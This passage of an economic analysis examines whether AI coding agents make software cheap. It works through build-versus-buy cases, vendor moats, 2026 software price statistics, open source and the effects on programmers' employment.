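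In the same survey, 60 percent of respondents had built software without their IT department's oversight in the past year. This makes building look cheaper than it is, because the team leaves out some of the cost of organizing the work. The company may have to pay that cost later, for example when someone discovers that an unreviewed program holds customers' addresses.

Retool gives the example of Harmonic, which helps investors find startups. Harmonic's head of automation rebuilt a $20,000-a-year product because the vendor's support was so slow that rebuilding took less time than waiting for help. He may have cared less about the price than about the trouble of dealing with the supplier, which is one of Coase's transaction costs. Harmonic now has 33 internal apps, but they run on Retool and connect to products Harmonic still rents, including Salesforce and Slack.

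Harmonic is therefore both building and buying. Nitzan Shapira, who runs a company that sells software for handling employees' requests, told IT Brew that large companies may prefer this arrangement in 2027. They would buy a foundation that already deals with security and user accounts, and build the parts specific to them. This approach might spread further than building from scratch, and vendors would still have plenty to sell.

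### The second year

There seem to be no good figures on how many homemade replacements last into a second year. Neither McKinsey nor Retool reports how old the tools were or what had happened to earlier ones. Retool did find that 51 percent of respondents had built software that their teams were using, but some of those programs may have been only a week old. A tool built with a coding agent in December 2025 is only now about a year old.

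The available evidence is mostly the opinion of people who sell software. Shapira says that companies have seen what can go wrong and may not want to be responsible for maintenance. Čurn, of Apify, expects buying to become more attractive in 2027, partly because he thinks AI companies will stop subsidizing tokens. Anthropic's accounts give only limited support to the idea that tokens are subsidized, since its customers as a whole pay far more than it costs to serve them, though it could still be losing money on some heavy users with flat-rate subscriptions.

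Entrepreneur's *AI Agents Made Code Cheap. Here's How Software Companies Can Still Win* recommends asking whether a homemade tool will still be worth maintaining in 18 months. That question is sensible for a tool that took months to build or holds records the company can't easily move, but it matters less for a cheap one. If rebuilding Harmonic's $20,000-a-year product took $8,000 of staff time, the replacement would pay for itself in about five months. If Harmonic abandoned the replacement after a year and went back to the vendor, it would have saved $12,000, less the cost of upkeep and moving its data twice.

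### Superhuman's notetaker

Earlier this year Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, built a meeting notetaker and let a few users try it, but then bought one instead. The co-founder of Bluedot, which sells notetakers, reports in TechRadar that Superhuman's chief executive said the company had learned from the trial how hard a notetaker is to build.

The main parts of a meeting-notes tool are easy to get, because any developer can rent recording, transcription and summaries from other companies. Awkward cases are harder to handle. For example, if someone in a meeting wonders aloud about giving a customer a discount, the notes shouldn't list the discount as agreed.

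But Superhuman wanted a notetaker to offer its own paying customers, and it is now connecting the one it bought to its email, calendar and document apps. A company that only wants notes of its own meetings could put up with a worse one, so the case is weaker evidence about in-house tools than about products for sale. The prototype may still have been useful, because it gave Superhuman a cheap way to learn what makes a notetaker good before it bought one. Other buyers could use coding agents in the same way.

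### Anthropic and its suppliers

On 30 November, Anthropic appeared to choose building over buying. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for laws on advanced AI and described steps that Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. According to the German article *Autodesk Aktie* (2026), one of these steps is to replace outside software as far as possible with tools that Anthropic builds using AI. Anthropic named no vendors, but six large American software companies lost almost $12 billion in market value that day because investors feared that other companies would also build their own tools.

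Like the essay, this measure was about safety. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* lists it with restricted computing environments, which make Anthropic's models harder to steal, and the repair of more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Every outside program gives attackers another way in, possibly through the vendor. In Coase's terms, this risk adds to the cost of buying.

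Few companies have as much reason as Anthropic to build their own software. A furniture maker has much less to fear from spies, so buying software is less risky for it. Anthropic also has many engineers and can use Claude for what it costs to run. It should therefore be one of the first companies to replace its suppliers, which makes it a poor guide to what the furniture maker will do. If even Anthropic kept renting some of its software, that would be more informative, because companies with less reason to build would probably do the same.

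Anthropic seems to subscribe to Salesforce, the best-known program for keeping track of customers. In August, Amodei said that Anthropic and Salesforce were large users of each other's services, according to Exame's *Dario Amodei diz que Anthropic, do Claude, 'não tem interesse em destruir'* (2026). After the November essay, Robin Washington, Salesforce's chief operating and financial officer, said Amodei's remark hadn't affected Anthropic's use of Salesforce. She thought Anthropic would already have replaced the product if it had wanted to, according to udn's *AI帶給軟體股兩樣情 Salesforce失色重挫10%、Snowflake大漲10%*.

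Washington is in a good position to know whether a customer has left, but her argument about the future is weaker. Replacing the system that holds a company's customer records can take years, and the agents that might make it practical have only recently become good enough to try. Amodei was also describing work that Anthropic had not finished.

### What protects a seller

A company that sells software needs a moat against competitors who might copy its product and customers who might make their own. One common moat is the switching cost, which is the money, time and risk involved when a customer changes to another product.

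Suppose a rival offers an equally good program for $10,000 a year, but switching would cost the customer $30,000 in staff time, retraining and lost work. If the customer expects to use the new program for three years, the current vendor can charge just under $20,000 a year without losing the customer. If agents cut the switching cost to $6,000, the vendor's limit falls to $12,000.

Alderson thinks AI agents are already making it easier to switch programs. An agent can export a customer's data from one program, rearrange it and load it into another. If the vendor offers no convenient export, the agent can work out how the web app functions and extract the data that way. But moving the data is only part of switching. Staff still have to learn the new program, and someone has to take responsibility if records such as last year's invoices are lost.

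In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei gave three examples of moats that he expected to last even when code is no longer hard to write: relationships with customers, know-how about how a field works, and unique domain knowledge. He advised software companies to list their moats and accept that some would disappear while others became relatively more important. When Chang pointed out that developers can switch from Claude to a rival in an afternoon, he replied that Anthropic relied on having the better model and had never relied on customers being unwilling to leave. A company can evidently grow very fast even when its customers can leave easily, so easier switching should do the most harm to vendors whose customers stay only because leaving is difficult.

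Know-how protects a software vendor better from competitors than from customers. A hospital, for example, probably knows its own routines better than any vendor does. But the vendor can add experience of how 200 other hospitals handle the same kinds of problems, including mistakes this hospital hasn't made.

Alderson is more pessimistic about margins. As the shortage of people who can build software ends, he expects selling to hold companies back instead. He compares selling to performing a string quartet, which takes four musicians as long as it did in 1800. As other work becomes more productive, the quartet becomes relatively more expensive, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. If a software company spends $1 million building a product and $1 million selling it, and building becomes ten times cheaper, selling rises from half of the total cost to about 91 percent.

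He uses this to argue against the "software factory", a company that would have agents make hundreds of products, each for a different small market. Each product would need its own buyers, who now receive more marketing than before. He expects software products to survive, but with much smaller markets. His evidence that selling is slow comes mainly from his own experience selling to other businesses, where several people may have to approve a purchase.

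Slow selling hurts new companies but helps established ones, which won most of their customers years ago. Someone who copies a well-known program for $10,000 still has to persuade its users to switch. The established company's advantage is much the same as the customer relationships on Amodei's list. That advantage doesn't stop a customer from building its own program, though the customer may have trouble getting its staff to use it.

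### A task tracker

A task tracker, a shared list of who is doing what and by when, is probably the easiest business program to replace. The design is familiar, the code is simple, and most of the data is out of date within months, so a company can switch without transferring much of it. Entrepreneur predicts that tools that only move items between columns and send status updates will disappear soon.

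If a tracker costs $12 per user per month, a company with 100 users pays $14,400 a year. The $500 tool from the earlier example, with two hours of upkeep a month, would cost $2,420 in its first year and $1,920 in each later one. On these figures, building is cheaper for any company with more than about 17 users. Large companies have the most to gain, because the subscription bill rises with every user while the cost of upkeep hardly changes. But they also have more to do before they can use a homemade tool. Shapira points out that security, compliance and data privacy become harder to handle as a company grows.

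A saving of $12,000 a year isn't much for a company that pays 100 people. If the homemade tracker broke once and each of them lost an hour of work, at $50 an hour, the company would lose $5,000 of that saving. The vendor can also cut its price. Amodei's remaining moats are weak here, because a tracker needs little special knowledge and the customer may never have spoken to the vendor. So Alderson's account fits task trackers best, and their buyers should gain the most, whether or not they build their own.

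Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*, expects personal productivity software to lose customers first, because one person can decide to switch and do so easily. A shared tracker is slightly safer, since a whole team has to switch at once. Investors have already marked down some companies that sell such tools. Shares in monday.com, which sells project-management software, had fallen 42 percent in the year to mid-August, according to 中财网's *Anthropic二季收入超115亿 软件股集体大跌* (2026).

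### A customer database

A customer database such as Salesforce's holds a company's contacts, past sales and deals in progress. Alderson asks why a company would use a generic one when it could have one designed for its own business. An AI agent could produce the screens, and a firm with five salespeople and 300 customers might do well with a database it built itself.

At a larger company, the program also contains rules set over many years, such as which salesperson gets credit when two worked on a deal, who may offer a 20 percent discount, and which records the finance department sees. Other programs read from it and write to it. Before the company replaces it, someone has to find out which rules still matter, even though an agent can copy a million contacts overnight.

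A deal in August suggests how such a product might keep its customers even if they stop using its screens. *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude* (Nuñez, 2026) describes a plugin that lets salespeople look up and change live Salesforce data from Claude Cowork, without opening Salesforce. It came with 37 ready-made skills, such as preparing for a meeting or checking the state of a deal. The customer still pays Salesforce to keep the records and enforce the rules, and pays Anthropic for the agent.

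Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told CNBC that AI models depend on customer databases and don't replace them, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce reveals 'Claudeforce' in major new Anthropic AI deal*. He also said that nine of the ten leading AI companies use Salesforce and Slack, which Salesforce owns. This is better evidence than his opinion that companies will keep buying software, because those AI companies have some of the best coding agents and many people who know how to use them. They may have more urgent things to build, but that is also a reason to buy.

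The same deal could make Salesforce easier to leave later. Salespeople who do all their work in Claude don't have to learn new screens if their employer moves the records to a cheaper database, which removes one obstacle to switching. Salesforce also has to change how it charges, because an agent that does the work of several people doesn't need several subscriptions. It has introduced prices for customers who reach its services through outside AI tools, according to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at Valoir, doubts whether its revenue from AI can grow faster than its revenue per user shrinks, udn reports.

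Selland thinks products like Salesforce are safer for now, but that companies will replace them one workflow at a time. A company might first build its own tool for sales forecasts, then one for quotes, and eventually pay the vendor for little more than storing records. Harmonic's 33 apps could be an early example. They could equally make Salesforce more valuable to Harmonic, since it would have to repair every app that depends on Salesforce if it left.

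### A bank's core system

Cheap code makes the least difference to banks' core systems, which record what is in every account, post payments and calculate interest. Large banks have always been able to afford programmers, so the shortage Alderson describes was never the main thing stopping them from replacing these systems.

The risk comes from switching systems. If a bank moves two million accounts to a new system and one in 10,000 ends up with a wrong balance, 200 customers have the wrong amount of money. To prevent this, the bank might run both systems side by side for months and investigate every difference. Agents could help a great deal by explaining old code that nobody on the staff understands and writing tests for unusual loans. But the bank still has to satisfy its regulator, and it can't shorten a full year of interest calculations by writing code faster.

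Amodei's moats are strong in this case. A vendor that has moved 50 banks to its system knows which problems to expect, and a bank's directors may want a supplier with that record when something goes wrong. Switching costs also discourage a bank from replacing the system it already has, whether it bought that system or built it. In McKinsey's survey, 36 percent of respondents from financial institutions reported turning down a purchase, slightly above the average, but those purchases are much more likely to have been small internal tools than core systems.

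### Revenue and share prices

Established vendors are still growing. Salesforce (2026) reported revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter to October, up 13 percent from a year earlier. About $470 million of that came from Informatica, a data company it had bought; without it, revenue would have risen 8 to 9 percent. Benioff said in August that cancellations were close to their lowest level ever, according to Exame, though he gave no number. Snowflake, which stores and analyzes companies' data and earns more as they use it more, increased its revenue by 43 percent to $1.74 billion. These results don't rule out customers building their own software later, because a customer that decides to do so in 2026 may have a contract that runs until 2028.

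Salesforce's shares nevertheless fell 10.5 percent on 3 December. The company had forecast revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion for the next quarter, below the $12.34 billion analysts had expected, CNA reports. Investors also disliked its forecast that contracted revenue for the coming 12 months would grow by about 10 percent, down from 15 percent. Most of that slowdown comes from an acquisition rather than from AI. According to MarketBeat, buying Informatica had added about four percentage points to growth, an effect that ends once Salesforce has owned it for a year.

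A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so it can fall sharply while a company is doing well. In a simple model, a share is worth next year's payout to shareholders divided by the difference between the return investors require and the annual payout growth they expect. If they require 9 percent and expect growth of 5 percent, the share is worth 25 times the payout. If they lower their growth forecast to 4 percent, it is worth 20 times the payout, so the price drops by a fifth even if the company has lost no customers.

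Expectations can also change within hours. According to udn, Snowflake's shares rose about 10 percent after it published its results, then closed 5.2 percent lower the next day. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, had not reported losing any customers when Amodei's essay came out. *Workday Aktie* (2026) reports that the company's shares fell almost 5 percent in the morning that day and closed down 2.38 percent.

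## What has happened to software prices

Investors lowered their valuations of software companies in 2026, but by most measures software became more expensive. Amodei's prediction was about the cost of making a program, and sellers whose costs fall don't have to charge less, so rising prices don't directly refute it.

### From cost to price

Suppose 10,000 customers each pay $50 a year for a program that costs $10 per customer to serve and $200,000 a year to develop. The seller makes a profit of $200,000. If AI cuts the development cost to $20,000 and the price stays at $50, the profit rises to $380,000 and the customers gain nothing.

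A profit like that attracts competitors. If four companies offer equally good programs and customers can move freely between them, each can win customers by charging a little less than the others, until the price just covers costs. With 2,500 customers each, they need $18 per customer, $10 to serve the customer and $8 towards development. But if customers would rather pay $50 than retrain their staff, the price can stay at $50 however many rivals there are. Being free to leave doesn't help customers much either if nobody else sells what they need. Cheaper production therefore brings the price close to marginal cost only where there are many sellers and buyers can switch.

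The word "free" causes further confusion, because a program can be free to make, free of charge, or free to use over its life:

| | Cost to make | Price to the user | Cost to use for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Very high | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Open-source database in a company | High, for its authors | Nothing | Servers and staff |
| Homemade tool with two hours of upkeep a month | $500 | Nothing | $9,600 |
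| Rented program that AI wrote | Low | Monthly fee | The fees, plus staff time |

Headlines about free software suggest that nobody will charge for it. Price statistics cover only what sellers charge, but a company deciding what it can afford needs to know the cost over several years.

### A long fall and a sudden rise

US consumer software became cheaper for decades without coding agents. In a Federal Reserve note, *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) found that prices in this category fell by an average of 5.3 percent a year for 25 years, enough to bring a $100 program down to about $26. They think the likely causes include downloads replacing discs, outsourcing to cheaper countries, and competition from web services funded by advertising.

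Software prices stopped falling around the beginning of 2024. From November 2025 to March 2026, they rose about 20 percent, equivalent to a record annual rate of 73 percent.

The rise continued for a while, but more slowly. In June, prices were a record 17 percent higher than a year earlier, according to *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026), written for the broker Charles Schwab. In July the yearly increase reached 21.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the index. The bureau's *Consumer Price Index* (2026) shows that prices then fell by 2.2 percent in August, rose by 0.4 percent in September and fell by 1.5 percent in October. There is no yearly rate for October because the bureau collected no prices in October 2025, when its funding had lapsed.

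Prices have fallen by a net of about 3 percent since July but are still roughly 18 percent higher than in December 2025. Even the direction of the latest changes is uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026) gives a standard error of 1.27 percentage points for a monthly change in this category, so October's fall of 1.5 percent could easily be chance.

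In Britain, by contrast, the annual change in software prices went from a 3.3 percent fall in September to a 4.2 percent rise in October, according to LBC's *What factors helped lift inflation in October*. A swing of more than seven percentage points in a month suggests that these figures are noisy too. Still, if AI were making consumer software much more expensive everywhere, British prices would probably have risen well before October.

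### Flash drives

Part of the American rise comes from flash drives, which the index covers along with software and blank discs. Barbarino and colleagues found that the 20 best-selling flash drives had become 69 percent more expensive since November. AI data centers use the same kind of memory chip, so the AI boom made flash drives scarce and raised the index.

The size of this effect depends on the weight of flash drives and discs in the index. The bureau doesn't publish that weight, but households' reported spending suggests it is 11 percent. A statistical model suggests 30 percent for recent years, though it fits the data poorly. Barbarino and colleagues used 30 percent and estimated that flash drives and discs accounted for 21 of the 73 points, leaving 52.

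On the same assumptions, software prices alone rose at an annual rate of 74 percent, slightly faster than prices in the whole category. The corrected figure of 52 percent is lower because it treats the flash drives and discs, which made up 30 percent of the basket, as if their prices had stayed the same.

This odd result comes from the blank discs. Barbarino and colleagues gave flash drives, DVDs, CDs and Blu-ray discs equal weight. The discs' prices had hardly changed, so the group rose by only 19.5 percent over the four months, about as much as the index. Few households can still be spending as much on blank CDs as on flash drives. If flash drives made up all of the 11 percent, software would have risen by about 14 percent instead of 20. If they made up all of the 30 percent, they would explain the entire rise.

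### Better programs at higher prices

A price index should compare like with like, so a program that costs 10 percent more and does 10 percent more hasn't really become more expensive. The bureau does not explicitly adjust for software quality. It follows the price of the same product from month to month, which used to capture improvements indirectly. When a shop began selling version 6 of a program for $100, it might cut version 5 from $100 to $85, and the index would record a fall of 15 percent.

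Subscriptions have no old version to discount. If a $10 subscription improves every week and still costs $10, the index shows no change. If the price rises to $12, the index shows a 20 percent increase, however much the program has improved.

To estimate what the index misses, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 117 benchmark results. The newer models scored 39.4 percent better on average. Consumer software obviously didn't improve that much in four months, so they tried assuming that a quarter or a half of the gain reached it:

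| Correction | Annual rate of increase, November 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 73.1% |
| Remove flash drives and discs | 52.0% |
| Also assume a quarter of AI's improvement | 22.0% |
| Assume half of AI's improvement instead | 1.1% |
| Assume the old trend simply continued | −5.3% |

The adjustment for quality makes the biggest difference and has the weakest support. The category includes video games, which don't improve when Claude gets better at mathematics. A spreadsheet with an AI assistant may be much better, but only for people who use the assistant. Nobody measured either the quarter or the half. The last row is even less plausible as a description of what happened, since the old trend had ended two years earlier. Barbarino and colleagues offer it only as an upper limit on the error.

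They also point out that prices may have risen partly because customers are using more. Suppose a $20 monthly subscription includes an AI assistant, and the average customer's requests cost the seller $2 a month. If customers triple their use, those requests cost $6, and the seller may raise the subscription to $24. The index records a 20 percent price increase, although the extra $4 pays for the additional AI use.

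Barbarino and colleagues conclude that between a quarter and well over half of the category's contribution to inflation may be measurement error. That range is reasonable, but it leaves some real increase. Even their most generous adjustment for quality only brings prices back to about where they started, so at best consumer software prices stayed roughly flat.

Data for later months are harder to correct. Richter (2026), in *Inflation Refuses to Go Back into the Bottle*, reports that computers, software and related equipment together cost 14.6 percent more in October than a year earlier. But Apple raised MacBook and iPad prices by 17 to 25 percent in June because of the cost of memory, as Hoenig notes, so the combined figure is weak evidence about software prices.

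### What sellers receive

Producer prices are a useful check because they measure what software companies receive, including from business customers, and exclude flash drives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026) shows that prices for application software, which includes most of the programs people use directly, rose 9.3 percent between November 2025 and March 2026. In November the index was only 9 percent above its June 2009 level, so prices rose about as much in four months as they had in the previous 16 years.

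A broader index for software publishers fell by 0.9 percent over the same four months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026). In March it was only 6 percent above its level in December 2003, while prices in general had risen far more. If both indexes are right, other kinds of software must have become cheaper while applications became more expensive. The changes may also be partly seasonal, since Barbarino and colleagues note that producer prices for software followed similar patterns early in 2023 and 2024 and seemed to be slowing by April.

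The 9 percent rise in application prices is probably the best single estimate of how much software prices rose that winter. It is less than half the rise in the consumer index and falls between the highest and lowest estimates that the consumer data give under different assumptions about flash drives.

### What businesses pay

Businesses mostly negotiate what they pay for software, so their contracts are better evidence than list prices. Vertice, a company that helps businesses buy software, says it handled over $75 billion of its customers' spending in 2026. According to Vertice's *SaaS inflation rate* (2026), SaaS prices were rising at 16.4 percent in June, 12.9 percent in July, 12.7 percent in August and, based on early data, 14.3 percent in September.

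Vertice has an interest in these numbers, because companies that fear price increases are more likely to pay for help with buying. It says its customers get an average discount of 32.8 percent from list prices, so the increase a vendor proposes at renewal may be quite different from the one the customer accepts. But some vendors remove features from a plan without lowering its price, which would make the real increase larger than the stated one.

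Salesforce's results are some evidence that customers don't pay the full increase. If a vendor raised all its prices by 13 percent and kept its customers, its revenue would eventually grow by 13 percent. Excluding the company it bought, Salesforce's revenue grew by 8 to 9 percent. Salesforce is only one vendor, though, and customers on multi-year contracts won't be paying the latest prices yet.

Total spending on software is growing quickly. In July, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that the world would spend $1,468 billion on software in 2026, up 15.5 percent from $1,271 billion in 2025. This was $35 billion more than the $1,433 billion it had forecast nine months earlier (Gartner, 2025), although investors had become much more pessimistic about software companies in the meantime.

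More spending can mean higher prices, more software, or both. If prices rose by 13 percent, as Vertice's data suggest, a 15.5 percent increase in spending means that customers bought only about 2 percent more software. If prices rose by 5 percent, they bought 10 percent more. The spending totals include tools that people pay for to make their own programs, but not the programs themselves, so homemade software could boom without showing up in these figures.

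### Products that AI can copy

If cheap coding is already pushing prices down, the effect should appear first in products that customers or new competitors can easily copy. Ranking Atlas looked for this pattern in the lowest monthly price of 65 SaaS products in January 2020 and in 2026. Its founder, Daniel Grainger, sees a clear line between products that AI can replicate and those that it can't. IT-Online published these median changes:

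| Category | Price change, 2020 to 2026 | Ranking Atlas's label |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics | +81% | Resistant to AI |
| Personnel | +67% | Resistant |
| Accounting | +53% | Resistant |
| Customer support | +50% | Resistant |
| Project management | +2% | Replicable |
| Customer databases | 0% | Replicable |
| Developer tools | 0% | Replicable |
| Visual design | −39% | Replicable |

General consumer prices rose by more than a quarter over those years, so a product with the same price in 2026 as in 2020 became about a fifth cheaper relative to other things. The task manager Asana, for example, has cost $10.99 per user per month since 2020.

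The pattern fits Amodei's argument but doesn't show that AI caused the price changes. Ranking Atlas compared only two dates, and for most of the time between them, coding agents either didn't exist or weren't good enough to build a replacement. The price of Vtiger's customer database fell 64 percent, but that could have happened in 2021. Products that are easy to copy with AI were also easy to copy by hand, so they probably had more competitors all along.

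The labels are questionable too. Marketing software became 58 percent more expensive although AI is good at writing advertisements, which is explained by customers supposedly finding it hard to switch. Asana is listed among the products that AI has supposedly not yet replicated, even though project management is labeled "replicable". Categories average only five or six products, so one or two companies' decisions can change a median a great deal.

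Ranking Atlas also left out vendors that had changed how they charge, because it couldn't compare their prices. That is sensible, but it removes the companies that have responded most to AI. The study covers only the cheapest plans, and a vendor can keep the price of that plan the same to attract small customers while raising prices for large ones.

### Software that costs money every time someone uses it

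Although AI makes programs cheaper to write, AI features make them more expensive to run. An ordinary spreadsheet has almost no marginal cost, but one with an AI assistant has a noticeable one because it uses tokens whenever someone asks it a question. Gartner (2025) observed that AI features had become ubiquitous in software that companies already owned and that "these features cost more money".

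Charging a flat fee per user becomes risky when each AI request costs the vendor money. Suppose a vendor charges $20 per user per month, ordinary hosting and support cost $2, and each AI request costs 4 cents. A user who makes 100 requests a month costs $6 and leaves the vendor $14. One who makes 1,000 costs $42, so the vendor loses $22. Before AI, heavy users cost little more than light ones, and vendors welcomed them because they were unlikely to cancel.

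The vendor could raise the fee for everyone, but then light users would pay for heavy ones and have more reason to leave. If they left, the average cost of serving the remaining users would rise, and the vendor would have to raise the fee again. Charging for use avoids this. At $10 a month plus 6 cents per request, the light user pays $16 and the heavy user pays $70, and both are profitable. The light user's bill has fallen by a fifth while the heavy user's has more than tripled, so whether the price went up depends on how much a customer uses the software.

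Per-user fees also bring in less when AI agents replace users. A vendor can charge for results instead, as HubSpot does at $0.50 per resolved conversation. Suppose a company pays $20 a month per person for software used by 100 support staff, or $2,000. If an agent resolves 3,000 conversations a month for $1,500 and the company keeps 40 staff on the system for $800, its software bill rises to $2,300, but it saves far more in wages. Spending on software can therefore grow even if each piece of software is cheap, because software is taking over work that companies used to pay people to do.

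In Dixit and Stiglitz's model, AI could make a program free to write and still raise its price. If the price is four times the marginal cost of serving a user, and AI features raise that cost from $2 to $5, the price rises from $8 to $20. Real sellers don't follow such a simple rule, but they still have to cover the higher running cost.

This effect may not last, because each AI task keeps getting cheaper. If the cost per request fell by 40 percent, to 2.4 cents, the heavy user in the example would cost $26 instead of $42. Sellers may use the savings to offer more AI instead of lowering prices, as they have tended to do so far. General computing costs account for little of the recent price increases. Barbarino and colleagues report that producer prices for data processing and hosting have risen an average of only 1.9 percent a year since the pandemic.

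Many programs, such as a wedding seating planner or a simple stock list, don't need AI once it has written them, so they have no such running cost.

### Software that was already free

Open-source software is a good test of what "free" means in practice, because anyone may copy its code without paying and companies have used it for decades. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by the economists Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, estimates that the most widely used open-source code would cost about $4 billion to write again and is worth about $8.8 trillion to the companies that use it.

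The two figures differ by a factor of about 2,000 because the economists defined value as what companies would spend if open source didn't exist and each had to write its own version of everything it uses. By that definition, a component that costs $100,000 to write once is worth $200 million if 2,000 companies use it.

Companies wouldn't all write their own replacements for open-source software. Most would buy a commercial substitute, share the cost or do without, so $8.8 trillion is far more than they would pay. The estimate also depends on the price of coding. If AI made coding 20 times cheaper, the same method would value open source at $440 billion, although the software would be just as useful. For the same reason, a program that a company makes for $500 may be worth more than $500 to it.

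Companies that use open source still pay for servers, for engineers who install and update it, and often for someone to call when it fails. Red Hat built a large business selling support and tested versions of Linux, whose code is free, and IBM bought the company for about $34 billion in 2019. In December 2021, when a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what a program does, became public, companies around the world had to search their systems for copies of it. Many had it only because it came inside other programs.

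Free software also hasn't forced sellers of similar products to stop charging. LibreOffice, which descends from the StarOffice suite that Sun gave away to challenge Microsoft, can handle most ordinary letters and spreadsheets. Microsoft still charges for Office, partly because customers want their files to look the same on everyone's computer. Software companies also build open-source components into products they sell. These components reduced the companies' cost of developing the first copy, but worldwide spending on software still grew to well over a trillion dollars.

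This precedent may understate what coding agents will change. Most open-source code consists of parts that take programming skill to use, but an agent can turn a free database into a booking system for a hairdresser who has no such skill. Cheap coding could therefore let people without technical skills use a lot of software that has been free for years, though they would be responsible for maintaining it.

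### Prices and a prediction with no date

Amodei gave no date, so one year of rising prices can't prove him wrong. Prices could also lag behind costs for several years. A company that set out to make a cheaper rival in early 2026 has had to build it, find customers and wait for those customers' existing contracts to end.

If "essentially free" means a hundredth of today's price, software prices would take about 85 years to fall that far at their old rate of decline of 5.3 percent a year. To do so in ten years, they would have to fall by 37 percent a year, and to do so in five, by 60 percent a year. If prices rose by 10 percent in the first of those five years, they would have to fall by 69 percent in each of the other four.

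The evidence of 2026 therefore counts much more against a short deadline than against a long one. Suppose someone thought in January that software had a 50 percent chance of becoming nearly free to buy by 2036. They might have given a year of rising prices a probability of 60 percent if the forecast was right and 80 percent if it was wrong. After such a year, the forecast's chances should fall to 43 percent. Rising prices would have been much harder to explain with a deadline of 2029. If their probability was only 20 percent when that forecast was right, and still 80 percent when it was wrong, its chances should fall from 50 to 20 percent.

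The most informative prices over the next year or two will be those of products that have no AI features and are easy to copy, such as a plain task tracker. If companies still accept increases of more than 10 percent when they renew subscriptions to such products, sellers are probably keeping most of what cheap coding saves. If the price of the tracker falls by half while accounting software keeps getting more expensive, the savings will have started to reach customers, at least for the simplest products.

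## What cheaper software means for programmers' jobs

Programmers can gain from falling software prices, because customers who pay less for each program may order more of them. If sellers keep the savings instead of lowering prices, customers have no reason to order more, and sellers can meet the same demand with fewer programmers. The last step in the argument, from cheap software to disappearing careers, therefore depends on how much more software customers order when prices fall and on how much of the work people still do.

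### Tasks, jobs and careers

Writing code is one of many tasks in a software developer's job. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers also analyze what users need, plan how the parts of a program will work together, and test, maintain and document it. The bureau adds that writing code "is not their primary responsibility".

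The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts computer programmers, who mostly turn other people's designs into code, separately from software developers. Programmers' median pay is $100,390 a year, compared with $135,980 for developers. The bureau expects the number of programmers to fall by 7 percent between 2025 and 2035, partly because of automation, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). Over the same decade, it expects the number of developers to grow by 10 percent, from about 1.72 million to 1.89 million. If AI takes over a task, the job that consists mainly of that task could thus shrink while the broader job keeps growing.

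The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) can't settle whether Amodei is right, because it assumes that technology will keep advancing at its historical rate rather than at the faster pace he predicts. The bureau warns that if technology advances much faster than it has in the past, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

A programmer's career typically starts with a junior job fixing small bugs under supervision, then progresses to taking charge of part of a program and eventually to deciding how whole systems should work. If companies stopped hiring juniors, everyone now employed could keep working, but newcomers could not start the career. Amodei's remark that whole careers "may not be present" is as consistent with that outcome as with mass layoffs.

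### When cheaper software means more work

Suppose AI reduces the labor in each program to a fraction a of what it was, and the price falls in step. The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price, the number of programs sold changes by a factor of a^(−e). Each program takes a times as much labor as before, so total labor changes by a factor of:

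a × a^(−e) = a^(1 − e)

When a is 0.1, each program needs a tenth as much labor as before. If e is 0.5, customers buy about 3.2 times as many programs, and total labor falls to 32 percent of its old level. If e is 1.5, they buy about 32 times as many, and total labor rises to 316 percent. If e is exactly 1, they buy ten times as many and total labor stays the same.

The Jevons paradox is the case in which e is greater than 1. The British economist William Stanley Jevons argued in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because cheaper steam power would make new uses worthwhile. Ford applies this argument to the software industry, with programmers' hours in place of coal and code in place of steam power.

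Nobody has a good measurement of e for software. Asher Bantock, head of research at the venture capital firm SignalFire, thinks it is high because engineers who become more productive find "an endless supply of backlog", according to IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard*. He thinks this is less true of other departments. Most companies do have long lists of unbuilt features, but these often aren't worth much, so the cost may have to fall a long way before anyone orders them. Demand can also run out. A hairdresser with a good booking system doesn't want a second one at any price, so e could be above 1 at first and below it later.

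The formula also assumes that the price falls along with the labor. If AI cut the labor per program to a tenth and sellers kept their prices the same, customers would buy the same number of programs and total labor would also fall to a tenth, whatever the value of e. The price increases of 2026 are therefore bad news for programmers at companies that sell software. But software publishers employ only about 10 percent of American developers. Many others write programs for their employers' own use, at companies such as banks, insurers and manufacturers. A bank pays what its internal programs cost to make, so it can order more as soon as that cost falls.

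Extra demand for software helps programmers only if they do the extra work. When a shopkeeper vibe codes a stock list, the shopkeeper's time counts as labor in the formula, but it doesn't give a programmer a job.

### When people do none of the work

If e is 1.5, the formula gives an absurd result as a approaches zero. The less work people do on each program, the more work there is in total, because the price approaches zero and demand grows without limit. In practice AI also costs money. Let t be the cost of tokens as a share of the program's old price. The new price is a + t, and total labor changes by a factor of:

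a × (a + t)^(−e)

The table shows what happens if tokens cost 5 percent of the old price:

| Labor left in each program | Total labor, e = 0.5, tokens free | Total labor, e = 1.5, tokens free | Total labor, e = 1.5, tokens at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 32% | 316% | 172% |
| One hundredth | 10% | 1,000% | 68% |
| One thousandth | 3% | 3,162% | 9% |

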